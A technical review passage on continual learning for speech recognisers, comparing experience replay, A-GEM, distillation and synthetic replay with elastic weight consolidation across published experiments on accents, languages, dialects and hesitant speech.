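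Vocabulary size would be a poor guide to setting the penalty strength λ for accents, because a new accent may use the same words as the old speech but require substantial changes in how the encoder processes sound. On and Beigi suggest lowering λ whenever performance on the old task improves during adaptation. They have not tested this, and it would require validation data from the old task.

The strength can also vary between layers. *Layers Matter* (2026) found that the early layers of six pretrained image networks were the most sensitive to changes, and proposes a penalty that shrinks steadily towards the output:

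$$\lambda_\ell=\frac{c}{\alpha^{\ell-1}},\qquad \alpha>1,$$

where $\ell$ is the layer number, $c$ the strength in the first layer and α the factor by which it falls from one layer to the next. On and Beigi likewise penalised Whisper's encoder four times as strongly as its decoder, but did not compare this with equal strengths.

The earlier speech results are a reason to be cautious about this pattern. Adapting Whisper to Lelepa changed the early encoder layers, which a strong penalty would hold in place. Training the output layer alone caused severe forgetting in a recogniser for English meetings, so a schedule that protects this layer least could expose one of the most vulnerable parts of a speech model.

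## Experience replay: what is stored and how it is mixed in

Experience replay (ER) keeps some recordings from the old domain in a replay buffer and trains the model on them again alongside the new ones. A weight penalty instead protects the old domain through Fisher scores, which summarise that domain before training on the new one begins.

### The loss and the training loop

Let $M$ be the buffer and $\ell(x,y;\theta)$ the ordinary loss on a recording $x$ with transcript $y$. The usual form of the objective, which *Axle Sensor Fusion for Online Continual Wheel Fault Detection* (2026) applies to faults in train wheels, is

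$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\beta\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(x,y)\in M}\ell(x,y;\theta),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the old recordings count. Chauhan and colleagues give the new data a weight of $\gamma$ and the old data $1-\gamma$, which strikes the same balance. For example, $\gamma=0.8$ corresponds to $\beta=0.25$.

Training on a new domain then goes as follows:

1. Fill the buffer with transcribed utterances from the domains learned so far. If it has a fixed size, each of $t$ domains gets $|M|/t$ places, and utterances from older domains make room for newer ones.
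2. Draw a batch of new utterances and a batch from the buffer.
3. Compute the loss on both and add the two gradients, with the weight $\beta$ on the old one.
4. Update the weights, and repeat from step 2 until training ends.
5. Add utterances from the new domain to the buffer.

If the buffer is a random sample of the old data, its average loss is an unbiased estimate of the average loss on all the old data, a property that *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) uses in its analysis. Imitating joint training would then require $\beta=N_{\text{old}}/N_{\text{new}}$, the ratio of old to new examples. But the estimate becomes unreliable once the model has trained on the buffer. After many repetitions, the loss on 200 stored utterances can be close to zero while the loss on the rest of the old domain has risen, so a larger $\beta$ is not always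 better when the buffer is small.

### What a few old recordings add to the gradient

Suppose training has moved the weights by $\Delta\theta$ from a minimum of the old loss. If the buffer represents the old domain well, replay and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) add these terms to the gradient for weight $i$:

$$\text{replay: }\ \beta\sum_j H_{ij}\,\Delta\theta_j\qquad\qquad\text{EWC: }\ \lambda F_i\,\Delta\theta_i .$$

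The replay term depends on how all the other weights have moved, whereas the EWC term depends only on weight $i$. In the earlier example, two weights compensate for each other and the old loss is $50(a+b)^2$. Suppose the new domain pulls each weight towards its own target with a curvature of 1, and $\beta=\lambda=1$. If the targets are 0.1 and −0.1, moving there does not raise the old loss. Both weights reach their targets under replay, but move only 1% of the way under EWC. If both targets are 0.1, moving there raises the old loss, and the weights stop at 0.0005 under replay and 0.001 under EWC.

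The replay gradient also stays up to date, since each training step computes it at the current weights. It covers weights added after the old training ended, too. In the Esperanto experiment by Kwok and colleagues, EWC could not restrain the marker for the new language. When replay includes an English recording, that marker is a wrong answer, so training lowers its probability.

However, a buffer protects only what its recordings cover. Two hundred short utterances might contain 1,800 words, many of them repeated, while a typical recogniser has 5,000 or more output tokens, so most tokens would never occur as a correct answer in the buffer. Replay does not preserve the scores of these tokens and may lower them a little further, as ordinary training on new data does.

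### Buffer size

The best evidence on buffer size comes from Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2026), who used plain replay as a baseline in four experiments in *Efficient Rehearsal for Continual Learning in ASR via Singular Value Tuning*. In the first three, they trained recognisers on different sequences of tasks: five English accents; audiobooks, then recordings with other microphones and accents; and five languages. In the fourth, they adapted a pretrained OWSM model to two varieties of Dutch. The table shows the average WER over all tasks at the end of training, with separate models for each task as the upper bound on performance.

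| Average WER (%) | English accents | Microphones and accents | Five languages | OWSM to Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.1 | 12.4 | 29.3 | 18.8 |
| Replay, 1 utterance per task | 14.8 | 9.4 | – | – |
| Replay, 20 utterances in all | 14.6 | 7.8 | 26.0 | 17.4 |
| Replay, 200 utterances in all | 14.5 | 6.4 | 23.0 | 16.7 |
| Separate models | 12.2 | 5.2 | 17.9 | 16.2 |

With 200 stored utterances, replay closed 83% of the gap between plain fine-tuning and separate models in the microphone experiment, but only 18% in the accent experiment. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme attribute the difference to the recordings. The English-accent task in Common Voice has 1,800 speakers and about nine words per utterance. The comparable task in the microphone experiment has 211 speakers, about 35 words per utterance and a third as many different words. A buffer of 200 utterances therefore holds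 almost four times as much speech in the microphone experiment and has less variety to represent. For the accents, raising the buffer to 2,000 utterances helped further, but forgetting remained higher than with a method that filters weight changes using a single utterance per task.

The average for OWSM understates how much the model still forgot with replay. English WER was 13.4% before adaptation, 24.3% after plain fine-tuning and 17.4% with 200 stored utterances, so replay prevented about 63% of the rise. The average looks better because it includes Common Voice Dutch, which counted as an old task but improved from 15.4% to 8.9% thanks to the new Dutch data.

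Results from a stream of accents support the same conclusion. In their 2023 experiments, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme let the model see each batch only once and did not tell it when the accent changed. They filled the buffer by reservoir sampling. Once the buffer's $M$ places are full, the $n$-th utterance enters with probability $M/n$ and replaces a random one, so every utterance seen so far is equally likely to be in the buffer. In the accent order that began with England, the average WER was 17.1% without protection against forgetting, 15.5% with 500 stored utterances and 15.1% with 2,000.

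When utterances vary in length, buffer size is better measured in minutes of speech than in number of utterances. Chang, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Towards Lifelong Learning of End-to-end ASR*, trained a CTC recogniser on newspaper readings, then audiobooks, then telephone conversations. They used the buffer to correct gradients, a method related to replay and described below. With an external language model, the average WER was 24.7% after plain fine-tuning, about 21% with 30 minutes of stored speech, 17.6% with 220 minutes and 13.4% with joint training. Five minutes seemed too little to protect accuracy on the newspaper readings, though it helped with the audiobooks.

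Storage space rarely limits experience replay. An hour of speech in Whisper's input format takes about 115 megabytes at 16 bits per value. For the largest Whisper model, EWC's anchor weights and Fisher scores take about 12 gigabytes at 32 bits per value, enough space for more than 100 hours of recordings.

### The share of old data in training

A simple way to mix the data is to add the buffer to the new training set and shuffle. As *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) notes for image models, the expected share of old data in a batch is then

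$$\frac{|M|}{|D_{\text{new}}|+|M|}.$$

If 200 old utterances are mixed with the 116,464 from the England task, they make up 0.17% of the combined data. With batches of 64, an old utterance would appear in about one batch in nine, far too rarely to counteract the gradients from the new data. *LibContinual* (2025), a paper on a software library for continual learning, calls this imbalance a critical problem with simple replay.

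Drawing a separate batch from the buffer at every step keeps the share of old recordings constant but repeats them much more often. In the January 2026 experiments, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme trained on each new task for ten epochs. If the old batches are as large as the new ones, each of the 200 stored utterances comes up about 5,800 times during the England task, compared with ten times under simple mixing, so the model can easily memorise them. A small $\beta$ can limit this effect, and Vander Eeckt and Van hamme chose between 0.1 and 1 for each buffer size. Joint training on American and English speech would correspond to a $\beta$ of about 3.

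Kordt and colleagues kept 10% of each dataset in a buffer and filled a quarter of every batch with these old recordings. After Whisper had been trained on three corpora of hesitant speech, its word error rate on audiobooks had risen from 3.5% to 7.1% with replay and to 8.4% with plain fine-tuning. Replay also had the best overall score for marking hesitations and repetitions, and this score even rose slightly on the earlier corpora.

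*Replay to Remember* (Pekarek Rosin and Wermter, 2023), an early study of German speech, compares two shares of replayed data. The models had already been fine-tuned on general German from Common Voice, so recordings from the old domain were available. Pekarek Rosin and Wermter adapted the models to voice commands from 30 speakers aged 50 to 99, spreading the old recordings over all batches at a share of either 10% or 20%.

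| Model and layers trained | Old data | Senior commands, WER (%) | General German, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small, before adaptation | – | 18.4 | 11.2 |
| Last six encoder and decoder layers | none | 3.2 | 24.5 |
| Last six encoder and decoder layers | 10% | 3.0 | 18.1 |
| Last six decoder layers | 10% | 5.0 | 17.6 |
| Last six decoder layers | 20% | 4.9 | 16.8 |
| XLSR-53, before adaptation | – | 18.4 | 12.8 |
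| All layers | none | 5.5 | 55.0 |
| All layers | 10% | 5.6 | 42.7 |
| All layers | 20% | 5.9 | 31.6 |

The training set held only about 2.2 hours of commands, so a 10% share would be roughly a quarter of an hour of old speech, yet this halved the damage to Whisper. Pekarek Rosin and Wermter conclude that at 20%, replay starts to reduce accuracy on the new domain, but the reduction is very small. XLSR-53 lost 0.3 points on the commands and gained 11 on general German, and Whisper improved slightly on both. A still larger share might have been better, since no run came close to recovering accuracy on general German.

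The timing of replay matters too. Hemati and Borth (2021), in *Continual Speaker Adaptation for Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, trained a speech synthesiser on one new voice after another. They considered running replay at the end of each epoch, or only after several epochs, but got the best results by shuffling the old examples into the new dataset. They argue that constantly replaying old examples keeps the weights from settling into a solution that suits only the newest speaker.

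### Which recordings to keep

Most speech studies select old recordings at random, within limits that keep the buffer balanced. In the multilingual experiments, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme give each language the same total weight, however many tasks it has. Kordt and colleagues favour utterances with rare hesitation markers, so that the buffer has about the same mix of markers as the full dataset. A small random sample could otherwise miss a rare marker.

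Some methods try to find more useful examples. Chang and colleagues compared random selection with two rules for choosing typical utterances. One rule kept the sentences that were most predictable under a language model of the old corpus, and the other kept recordings of about median length. Both rules took little effort and modestly reduced the average WER. With 30 minutes of speech, it was 27.4% with random selection, 26.9% with predictable sentences and 26.8% with median length.

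Chauhan and colleagues do nearly the opposite. They fill 60% of the slots in their buffer of telephone calls with difficult utterances, whose loss is more than 1.2 times the average, and the rest with random ones. They don't compare this with a fully random buffer, so its benefit is unknown. A high loss can also come from a wrong transcript, and replay would then repeatedly train the model on the same mistake. *Axle Sensor Fusion for Online Continual Wheel Fault Detection* describes another rule, which makes a trial update on the new data and replays the stored examples whose loss rises most. This targets forgetting directly but needs extra computation.

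The evidence for storing difficult examples is stronger for text than for speech. *SuRe* (2025) tested several versions of replay on a long sequence of language tasks, including one that keeps the examples to which a language model assigns the lowest probability. Doubling the buffer from 150 to 300 examples raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.4 points, depending on the version. At the same buffer size, the versions differed by up to four points, so the details of replay can matter more than doubling the buffer. The versions also differed in when new examples enter the buffer, so the choice of examples explains only part of that gap. Text datasets also lack noisy recordings, which can have a high loss because of the noise rather than the speech.

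### When the pretraining data are unavailable

Replay assumes that the old data are still available. Lee (2024) points out in *Teaching Foundation Models New Skills* that this fails for models such as Llama, whose training data are not open. Ugan, Pham and Waibel (2025) describe the same problem for speech in *Weight Factorization and Centralization for Continual Learning in Speech Recognition*. Developers therefore fill the buffer with public data instead. Kordt and colleagues use LibriSpeech audiobooks for Whisper, and Vander Eeckt and Van hamme use English and Dutch from Common Voice for OWSM.

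These stand-ins cover a tiny part of what the models can do. OWSM learned 151 languages, but the experiment tested only English and Dutch. Whisper's training included noisy recordings and many speaking styles that audiobooks lack. Since both studies measured forgetting on the same kind of speech they replayed, their results probably overstate how well replay protects the models' other abilities.

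Replay can also reduce forgetting of speech that isn't in the buffer. Chauhan and colleagues replayed only earlier telephone calls, and WER on read Hindi rose by 3.5 points instead of 5.8. That run also used a larger adapter and fewer new recordings per segment, so replay may not account for the whole difference. Adding read Hindi to the buffer reduced the rise further. Zaiem and colleagues found that replaying English audiobooks improved a Danish recogniser. A developer who cares about a particular language or kind of speech should still include some of it in the buffer.

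A pretrained model can also supply its own stand-in. Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training*, taught a Llama text model to handle speech in three stages: recognising it, producing it and answering spoken questions. For replay of the model's original abilities, they used questions and answers written by another Llama model. At stage $i$, the training set was

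$$D_i'=D_i\cup\bigcup_{j=0}^{i-1}\text{Sample}(D_j,\;s\,|D_i|),\qquad s=0.005,$$

where $D_0$ is the text stand-in. Every earlier dataset thus contributed examples equal to 0.5% of the new one. They compared replay with merging, a weighted average of the models from all stages, and with scaling down the low-rank adapter. The table shows accuracy on one set of general questions and on a test of following written instructions.

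| Accuracy (%) | Text to text | Speech to text | Speech to speech | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text model | 70.0 | – | – | 67.1 |
| No protection | 14.3 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Merging (linear) | 19.3 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Adapter scaled down | 16.0 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| Replay | 66.3 | 50.3 | 28.7 | 47.5 |
| Replay, then merging | 68.0 | 44.7 | 16.7 | 50.3 |

Replay restored most of the lost knowledge and made the model much better at the new task, because answering spoken questions depends on that knowledge. The ability to follow instructions recovered less. Merging after replay improved the text scores a little but nearly halved the accuracy of spoken answers.

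The comparison is less fair to the other two methods, merging models and scaling the adapter, than it looks in the table. Hsiao and colleagues reduced the adapter's scaling factor only from 16 to 15 or 14, at most an eighth. They had also trained the embeddings, the output layers and the last five attention layers in full, and scaling the adapter does not undo those changes. When merging, they gave the final model 90% of the weight and the original 2%. The experiment therefore shows that a small amount of replay can work very well, but not how well stronger merging or scaling would have worked.

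### Correcting gradients: A-GEM

Gradient episodic memory (GEM) uses the buffer to check each update. Let $g$ be the gradient on the new data and $g_M$ the gradient on stored examples. If their inner product is negative, a step that helps the new domain raises the old loss. GEM then looks for the nearest gradient that does not conflict with any earlier task. A-GEM, a cheaper version, checks only one gradient for the whole buffer, which gives a simple solution:

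$$\tilde g=g-\frac{g^{\top}g_M}{g_M^{\top}g_M}\,g_M\qquad\text{if } g^{\top}g_M<0 .$$

For $g=(2,-1)$ and $g_M=(1,3)$, the inner product is −1 and the corrected gradient is $(2.1,-0.7)$. This is perpendicular to $g_M$, so to a first approximation the step doesn't change the old loss. Replay with $\beta=1$ would instead use the sum, $(3,2)$, and lower the old loss. When the inner product is positive, the buffer has no effect on A-GEM's step. A-GEM can therefore prevent some new forgetting but does little to reverse forgetting that has already happened.

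This may explain its weak results in longer sequences. In the 2023 accent experiments of Vander Eeckt and Van hamme, a version of GEM for streams had an average WER of 16.5% with 2,000 stored utterances, compared with 15.1% for plain replay with the same number. Kordt and colleagues found A-GEM slightly better than replay after the first corpus, with a WER of 4.4% on audiobooks against 4.6%, but no better than plain fine-tuning after the third, at 8.4%. Kwok and colleagues got their good result with A-GEM while also making several changes to the decoder.

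The correction can also slow learning because it changes the direction of the update. Chang and colleagues used one constraint for the whole buffer, as A-GEM does. With random selection, this constraint lowered average WER from 30.9% to 27.4% but raised WER on the newest corpus from 28.8% to 30.4%.

### Replaying the old model's outputs

In distillation, the new model has to match the old model's probabilities on the stored recordings. For each output position, the loss is

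$$-\sum_{c}p_{\text{old}}(c)\,\log p_{\text{new}}(c),$$

with the sum over all tokens $c$. These probabilities carry more information than a transcript, for instance which other words the old model found plausible. They also pass on its mistakes. With 200 stored utterances, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme found almost no difference between distillation and plain replay for accents, with average WERs of 14.5% for both. Distillation was slightly better for the five languages, at 22.6% against 23.0%, but with only 20 utterances it was worse, at 27.6% against 26.0%.

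Distillation requires a copy of the old model during training. Dark experience replay avoids this by storing the old model's output logits. DER++ extends this method by also training on the correct answers. Wang and colleagues compared DER++ with plain replay on six speech tasks, with Whisper's encoder frozen and a buffer of 1,000 examples. DER++ was better at identifying speakers (73.2% against 67.9%) and recognising what a speaker wanted (98.4% against 91.0%). But its WER was higher, at 10.3%, compared with 6.9% for plain replay and 7.6% for plain fine-tuning.

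Transcription was the last task in the sequence, so the higher WER cannot come from forgetting it afterwards. More likely, matching the stored outputs from five other tasks limited how far the decoder could adapt to the final one. Stored outputs also take up a lot of space when the recogniser has a large vocabulary. Whisper produces 51,865 logits per token, so the logits for a 30-token transcript take about 6 megabytes at 32 bits per value, roughly 20 times as much as ten seconds of audio.

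### Synthetic speech

A speech synthesiser can replace the stored recordings. Tyndall, Azizah and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Continual Learning in Machine Speech Chain Using Gradient Episodic Memory*. They first trained a recogniser and a synthesiser on clean speech from one speaker, using transcripts for 30% of it. The two models then improved each other on the remaining 70%. Finally, the recogniser learned a version of the same corpus with loud white noise, while the synthesiser turned the new transcripts into clean speech for the buffer. The recogniser used 100 examples per task, with gradient episodic memory (GEM) instead of plain replay.

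| Character error rate (%) | Clean speech | Noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning noisy speech | 6.4 | 95.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 12.7 | 33.1 |
| GEM with synthetic speech | 11.1 | 15.5 |

Tyndall and colleagues report that synthetic replay reduced errors by an average of 40% compared with fine-tuning. Nearly all of that reduction came from noisy speech, which was the new task. On clean speech, the error rate still rose by 4.7 points, compared with 6.3 after plain fine-tuning, so synthetic replay prevented only about a quarter of the forgetting.

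The test was also easy for the synthesiser, which had to imitate a single voice in a quiet room. Accents, children's voices and telephone noise are much harder to reproduce. The synthetic speech also uses transcripts from the new task, so it preserves the sound of the old task but not its vocabulary. This did not matter here because both tasks came from the same books, but it would matter for a recogniser moving from medical dictation to customer calls.

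### Overfitting and limits on keeping recordings

A single stored recording can protect very little. In the January 2026 experiments, WER on American English was 18.2% with one stored utterance per accent, the same as after plain fine-tuning. Hemati and Borth did better with one example per voice by copying it ten times in the training data. In one sequence of German voices, a classifier then recognised the first speaker in all the synthesised samples, up from 20%. This is weak evidence because there were only five samples per speaker, and recognising words takes more than preserving the general character of a voice. With 20 different examples per speaker, the synthesiser kept all the German voices without copying.

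*LibContinual* observes that a larger buffer reduces overfitting but increases the risk to privacy. This conflict is sharpest for the speakers who would benefit most from adaptation, such as the people with dementia whose recordings Kordt and colleagues use. Chauhan and colleagues design their system for clinics where patient recordings are not allowed to leave the local device, so they keep the buffer on a laptop in the clinic. This satisfies rules about where data may go, but they stress that it does not formally guarantee privacy, because an attacker might still extract information from the model.

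Children's speech raises a similar problem. The US children's online privacy rule, COPPA, counts a recording of a child's voice as personal information, which online services may keep only as long as they reasonably need it for the purpose they collected it for. A company that adapts a reading tutor every term might have to delete the first recordings long before the last adaptation. It could store synthesised speech instead, as Hemati and Borth did in one version of replay, but a good imitation of a child's voice may be just as sensitive as the original.

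## The two methods compared on the same speech tasks

Experience replay requires a developer to keep old recordings, while elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does not, so replay is worth using only if it works better. Replay did work better in most studies that ran both methods on whole speech models, often by a wide margin. But several of these studies seem to have set the EWC penalty much too low or too high, and the most recent study, on hesitant speech, found that EWC had a lower ordinary word error rate (WER) than replay.

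### Ten new languages

CL-MASR (2023) remains one of the broadest comparisons. Della Libera and colleagues added ten languages, one at a time, to Whisper large-v2 and to a recogniser built on WavLM. Replay mixed 10% of the data from every earlier task into each new training set, and EWC used λ = 5. They also tested memory aware synapses, a related method that scores each weight by how strongly it affects the network's output. The average WER below is the mean over all eleven stages, including the starting point.

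| Model and method | Average WER (%) | Backward transfer | Intransigence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, plain fine-tuning | 98.5 | −84.6 | −4.2 |
| Whisper, EWC | 100.2 | −87.9 | −4.4 |
| Whisper, memory aware synapses | 68.1 | −0.6 | 38.6 |
| Whisper, replay | 50.8 | −13.2 | −0.8 |
| WavLM, plain fine-tuning | 91.6 | −54.7 | −10.2 |
| WavLM, EWC | 91.4 | −53.4 | −9.4 |
| WavLM, memory aware synapses | 83.1 | −1.4 | 33.2 |
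| WavLM, replay | 60.8 | −9.0 | −7.6 |

Replay roughly halved Whisper's average WER but raised WER on each new language by about three points. Even with replay, Whisper showed a good deal of forgetting. After it was trained on the first new language, Kinyarwanda, its WER on the ten original languages was about 34%, roughly three times the starting value.

EWC forgot about as much as plain fine-tuning and learned the new languages about as well, as one would expect from a penalty too weak to hold any weights near their old values. With memory aware synapses, Whisper kept its original languages almost intact, but its WER on the new languages averaged 39 points higher than with joint training. Both methods add a quadratic penalty and differ only in how they score the weights, so the result for memory aware synapses shows that this kind of penalty can limit forgetting in Whisper. CL-MASR tried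 only one penalty strength for each method, and it seems that the one for EWC was too weak and the one for memory aware synapses too strong.

Della Libera and colleagues suspect that the second penalty was too strong. They repeated the experiment with the same settings on FLEURS, using three original and three new languages. In that experiment, memory aware synapses did as well as replay on Whisper. They conclude that most of the methods are highly sensitive to the dataset and the settings.

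Replay also had a large buffer. The original languages had about 100 hours of training speech, so storing 10% of it gave replay about as much old speech as the ten hours of Kinyarwanda. By the last language, Interlingua, there were about 18 hours of old recordings and five hours of new ones. Other studies stored only 20 or 200 utterances, so this result is weak evidence of how replay performs with a small buffer.

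Two methods that give each language some weights of its own had an even lower average WER on Whisper, about 44%. Both require knowing the language of every recording at test time, and neither beat replay on WavLM.

### Different corpora and dialects of one language

Two studies from 2021 trained smaller recognisers from scratch and stayed within one language. Chang and colleagues used three English corpora. Without an external language model, their average word error rate (WER) was 31.6% with EWC, 30.9% with plain fine-tuning, and 27.4% with a method related to replay that uses stored speech to correct gradients.

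Chang and colleagues' EWC result differs from the one in CL-MASR. With the penalty, WER stayed at 25.1% on newspaper readings but rose from 38.8% to 39.3% on audiobooks and from 28.8% to 30.2% on telephone calls, the newest task. If the 1.4-point rise on telephone calls is more than chance, the penalty was strong enough to slow learning but still didn't reduce forgetting on the earlier tasks. Chang and colleagues write that they found λ "challenging to tune and never successful".

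Vander Eeckt and Van hamme compared the two methods more carefully in 2021, using their four groups of Dutch speakers. They stored 500 utterances per task and tried several ways of using them. Negative forward transfer here means that the model learned the new dialects less well than with plain fine-tuning.

| Method | Average WER (%) | Backward transfer | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 27.3 | −4.2 | 0 |
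| EWC | 28.3 | −0.7 | −4.8 |
| Replay, old batches at full weight | 28.0 | −3.4 | −1.7 |
| Replay, old data merged with new | 26.4 | −2.8 | −0.2 |
| Replay, old batches at reduced weight | 25.8 | −1.9 | −0.3 |
| Distillation on new recordings | 26.6 | −3.3 | +0.1 |
| Distillation on stored recordings | 25.0 | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| Joint training | 21.9 | +2.5 | +0.5 |

EWC forgot the least but also learned the worst, and it performed worse than plain fine-tuning overall. Compared with plain fine-tuning, it reduced forgetting by 3.5 points and learning by 4.8. Replay at reduced weight lowered forgetting by 2.3 points and learning by only 0.3. This is a much better tradeoff, even considering that a model that learns a dialect badly has less of it to forget.

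Vander Eeckt and Van hamme suggest that EWC did badly because the tasks were so similar. If the same weights matter for every dialect, the model can't learn a new dialect without changing those weights and forgetting earlier ones. The similarity also made it possible for later tasks to improve earlier ones. The third task was more speech from the Netherlands, close to the first, so training on it should have improved the first task as well. Joint training did improve the earlier tasks, by 2.5 points on average. A penalty that holds the important weights in place prevents this kind of improvement as well as forgetting.

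Replay also performed worse than plain fine-tuning when the old batches had full weight. The model had memorised its buffer. After the first adaptation, WER on the 500 stored utterances had fallen from 10.7% to 0.0%, while WER on other speech from the same task had risen from 27.1% to 32.7%, almost as high as the 33.0% after plain fine-tuning. Reducing the weight of the old batches lowered WER on this other speech to 30.6%, although the model still made almost no errors on the buffer.

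### Indian languages and districts

Javed, Bhogale and Khapra (2025), in *NIRANTAR*, compared the methods on data that had actually arrived in batches. Their collection holds 3,250 hours of speech in 22 Indian languages from 208 districts, and they treat each district as a domain with its own accents, vocabulary and topics. They arranged the data into three sequences. In the first, each step added a language. In the second, the model started with all the languages and each step added districts. In the third, each step could add both. The recogniser had 120 million weights and a separate decoder for each language, so the languages did not share an output layer.

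Javed and colleagues report the match error rate, which divides the number of errors by the total number of errors and correct words, so it cannot exceed 100%. When each step added a language, replay with only 3% of the old data clearly beat both EWC and memory aware synapses. When only the districts were new, the error rate fell over time with replay and with memory aware synapses, and memory aware synapses had good backward and forward transfer. When languages and districts arrived together, backward transfer improved over time for EWC and memory aware synapses but not for the other methods. They conclude that no method does consistently well in all three settings.

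These results are weaker evidence against replay than they may seem, because EWC did not come out ahead in any of the three. The evidence for penalties came from memory aware synapses. The good result with new districts is also hard to reconcile with the Dutch experiment, where both penalties failed on new dialects of a familiar language.

The settings may explain some of this. Javed and colleagues took λ = 5 for EWC from CL-MASR, where it apparently had no effect, although their model was much smaller and had a different design. They also cite CL-MASR for their memory aware synapses settings, but the two values are reversed. The penalty strength is 0.5 instead of 1, and the factor for the influence of earlier tasks is 1 instead of 0.5.

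### Speech with hesitations

EWC gets its best result in a June 2026 comparison by Kordt and colleagues. They adapted the small English version of Whisper to three corpora of hesitant speech and taught it new tokens that mark repetitions, pauses, fillers such as "um" and disruptions such as coughs. The first corpus was 12 hours of English spoken by Malaysian students. They scored the markers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and extra markers. They removed the markers before calculating WER. The last column shows WER on audiobooks after adaptation to all three corpora.

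| Method | Malaysian English, WER (%) | Audiobooks, WER (%) | Marker F1 | Audiobooks at the end, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.97 | 3.47 | 0.00 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 12.21 | 5.06 | 0.73 | 8.37 |
| Replay | 12.47 | 4.55 | 0.73 | 7.14 |
| EWC | 10.34 | 4.43 | 0.21 | 6.45 |
| Weight averaging | 9.64 | 3.41 | 0.00 | 4.68 |

After training on the first corpus, EWC's WER was two points lower than replay's on the new speech and about equal on audiobooks, but EWC had barely learned the markers. Weight averaging, which takes the mean of the weights before and after training, had the lowest WER on both kinds of speech but produced no markers.

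EWC's lead on the Malaysian speech probably has more to do with the markers than with forgetting. Every method that learned the markers, including plain fine-tuning, had a WER of about 12%, and the two that didn't had a WER of about 10%. This may be because a model that writes a marker in place of a real word loses that word once the markers are removed. Kordt and colleagues think learning the markers requires weight changes that conflict with ordinary recognition.

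Kordt and colleagues found some evidence that a few of the decoder's cross-attention heads, which select the parts of the audio to use for the next token, help produce filler markers. Switching off the five heads most closely tied to fillers removed 57% of the markers and raised WER by only 0.4 points, while switching off random heads made almost no difference to the markers. The same few heads were involved in every method that learned to write markers. If these heads also matter for ordinary speech, an EWC penalty would limit how much they could change, but Kordt and colleagues did not check their Fisher scores.

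The later stages give a fairer comparison of retention because all the methods started from the same model, which already wrote markers. Training continued on two corpora that include people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment. EWC ended 0.7 points below replay on audiobooks, even though replay had audiobook recordings in its buffer.

Replay remained better than EWC at the markers, with an F1 of 0.61 for repetitions and 0.23 for pauses, compared with 0.49 and 0.16. Weight averaging scored 0.63 on repetitions but only 0.09 on pauses, which were rare before the second corpus. The choice of method therefore depends on whether a developer wants plain transcripts or needs a record of every hesitation for a clinic. The study tested one model and one order of corpora, with a single setting for each method.

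### The theoretical case for stored examples

In their January 2026 paper on replay, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme cite two arguments for why it should beat penalties. The more abstract one comes from Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*. They fix some standard of acceptable performance and let $S_i$ be the set of all weight settings that meet it on task $i$. A method avoids forgetting if its weights after task $t$ satisfy

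$$\theta_t\in S_1\cap S_2\cap\dots\cap S_t$$

for every possible sequence of tasks. The method sees one task at a time, and carries forward only its current weights and whatever else it chooses to store. For EWC that would be the Fisher scores, and for replay the buffer.

To find such weights, a method must at least be able to determine whether any settings that suit all the old tasks also suit the new one. Knoblauch and colleagues show that this problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. It is hard even for linear models with a limit on prediction error.

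They also prove that under mild conditions an optimal method needs what they call perfect memory. Weight settings that perform equally well on every possible task form a group, and the method needs to remember only one setting from each group. But it must be able to do this for every group that is still acceptable, because the next task may rule out all the others.

An example with a single weight shows why this is a problem for EWC. Suppose the old domain accepts any value from 0.4 to 2.0, and training on it happened to stop at 0.5. A quadratic penalty centred on 0.5 treats 0.2 and 0.8 as equally bad, although only 0.2 is outside the acceptable range. Computing the loss on a few old recordings at each value would reveal the difference. Knoblauch and colleagues similarly argue that every penalty assumes a particular shape for the region of acceptable weights, and that this assumption is usually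 badly wrong.

However, the theorem concerns methods that never fail on any sequence, and no practical method comes close to that. Neither a buffer of 200 utterances nor a set of Fisher scores is perfect memory, and the proof does not establish which is the better approximation. Knoblauch and colleagues expect replay to work well when the weights that suit the stored examples are roughly those that suit the whole old task. The Dutch recogniser clearly fails this condition, with 0.0% WER on its buffer and 32.7% on the test set.

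In *Rehearsal revealed*, Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) trained an image classifier on one task and then on more tasks with replay. They measured the loss on the first task along the straight line between the weights before and after the later training. The loss rose steadily, with no peak along the way. They conclude from this that replay keeps the network in the low-loss region it found for the first task, or at its edge.

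In experience replay, the new task at first has much larger gradients than the stored examples, which the network already classifies correctly, so the updates mainly reduce the loss on the new task. As the loss on the stored examples rises, the updates change direction and follow the boundary of the region where that loss is low. The network ends up close to this boundary, where the stored examples are the least reliable guide to performance on the old task. Its loss on them was about zero there, while its loss on the rest of the old task was already high.

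Verwimp and colleagues tested this account by adding a few training steps on the buffer alone at the end of each task, to move the network away from the edge. With 100 stored images, accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 72.9% to 82.3%. With 1,000, it rose only from 90.2% to 91.8%, which is expected if smaller buffers describe the edge less accurately. On two harder image sets, the gains with 100 images were 0.7 and 4.1 points. Nobody appears to have tried this on a speech recogniser, although it needs little compute and the same overfitting occurs there.

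They did not run EWC, so their case against it rests on argument alone. They object that its estimate of the old loss holds only near the anchor weights, a limit that replay does not have. The objection is sound, but it implies only that EWC should do worse after large changes to the weights. It does not show how much the weights must change to learn a new accent or language.

### How fair the comparisons were to EWC

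The theory would explain why replay did better, but so would a badly chosen λ. CL-MASR also put EWC at a disadvantage in two other ways. To save memory, Della Libera and colleagues kept a penalty only for the latest task and halved the influence of earlier tasks on the scores. If each update halves the old scores, those from the original languages shrink to 0.2% of their initial values by the tenth new language. They also computed Whisper's first scores from Common Voice recordings of the original languages, as a proxy for its original training data.

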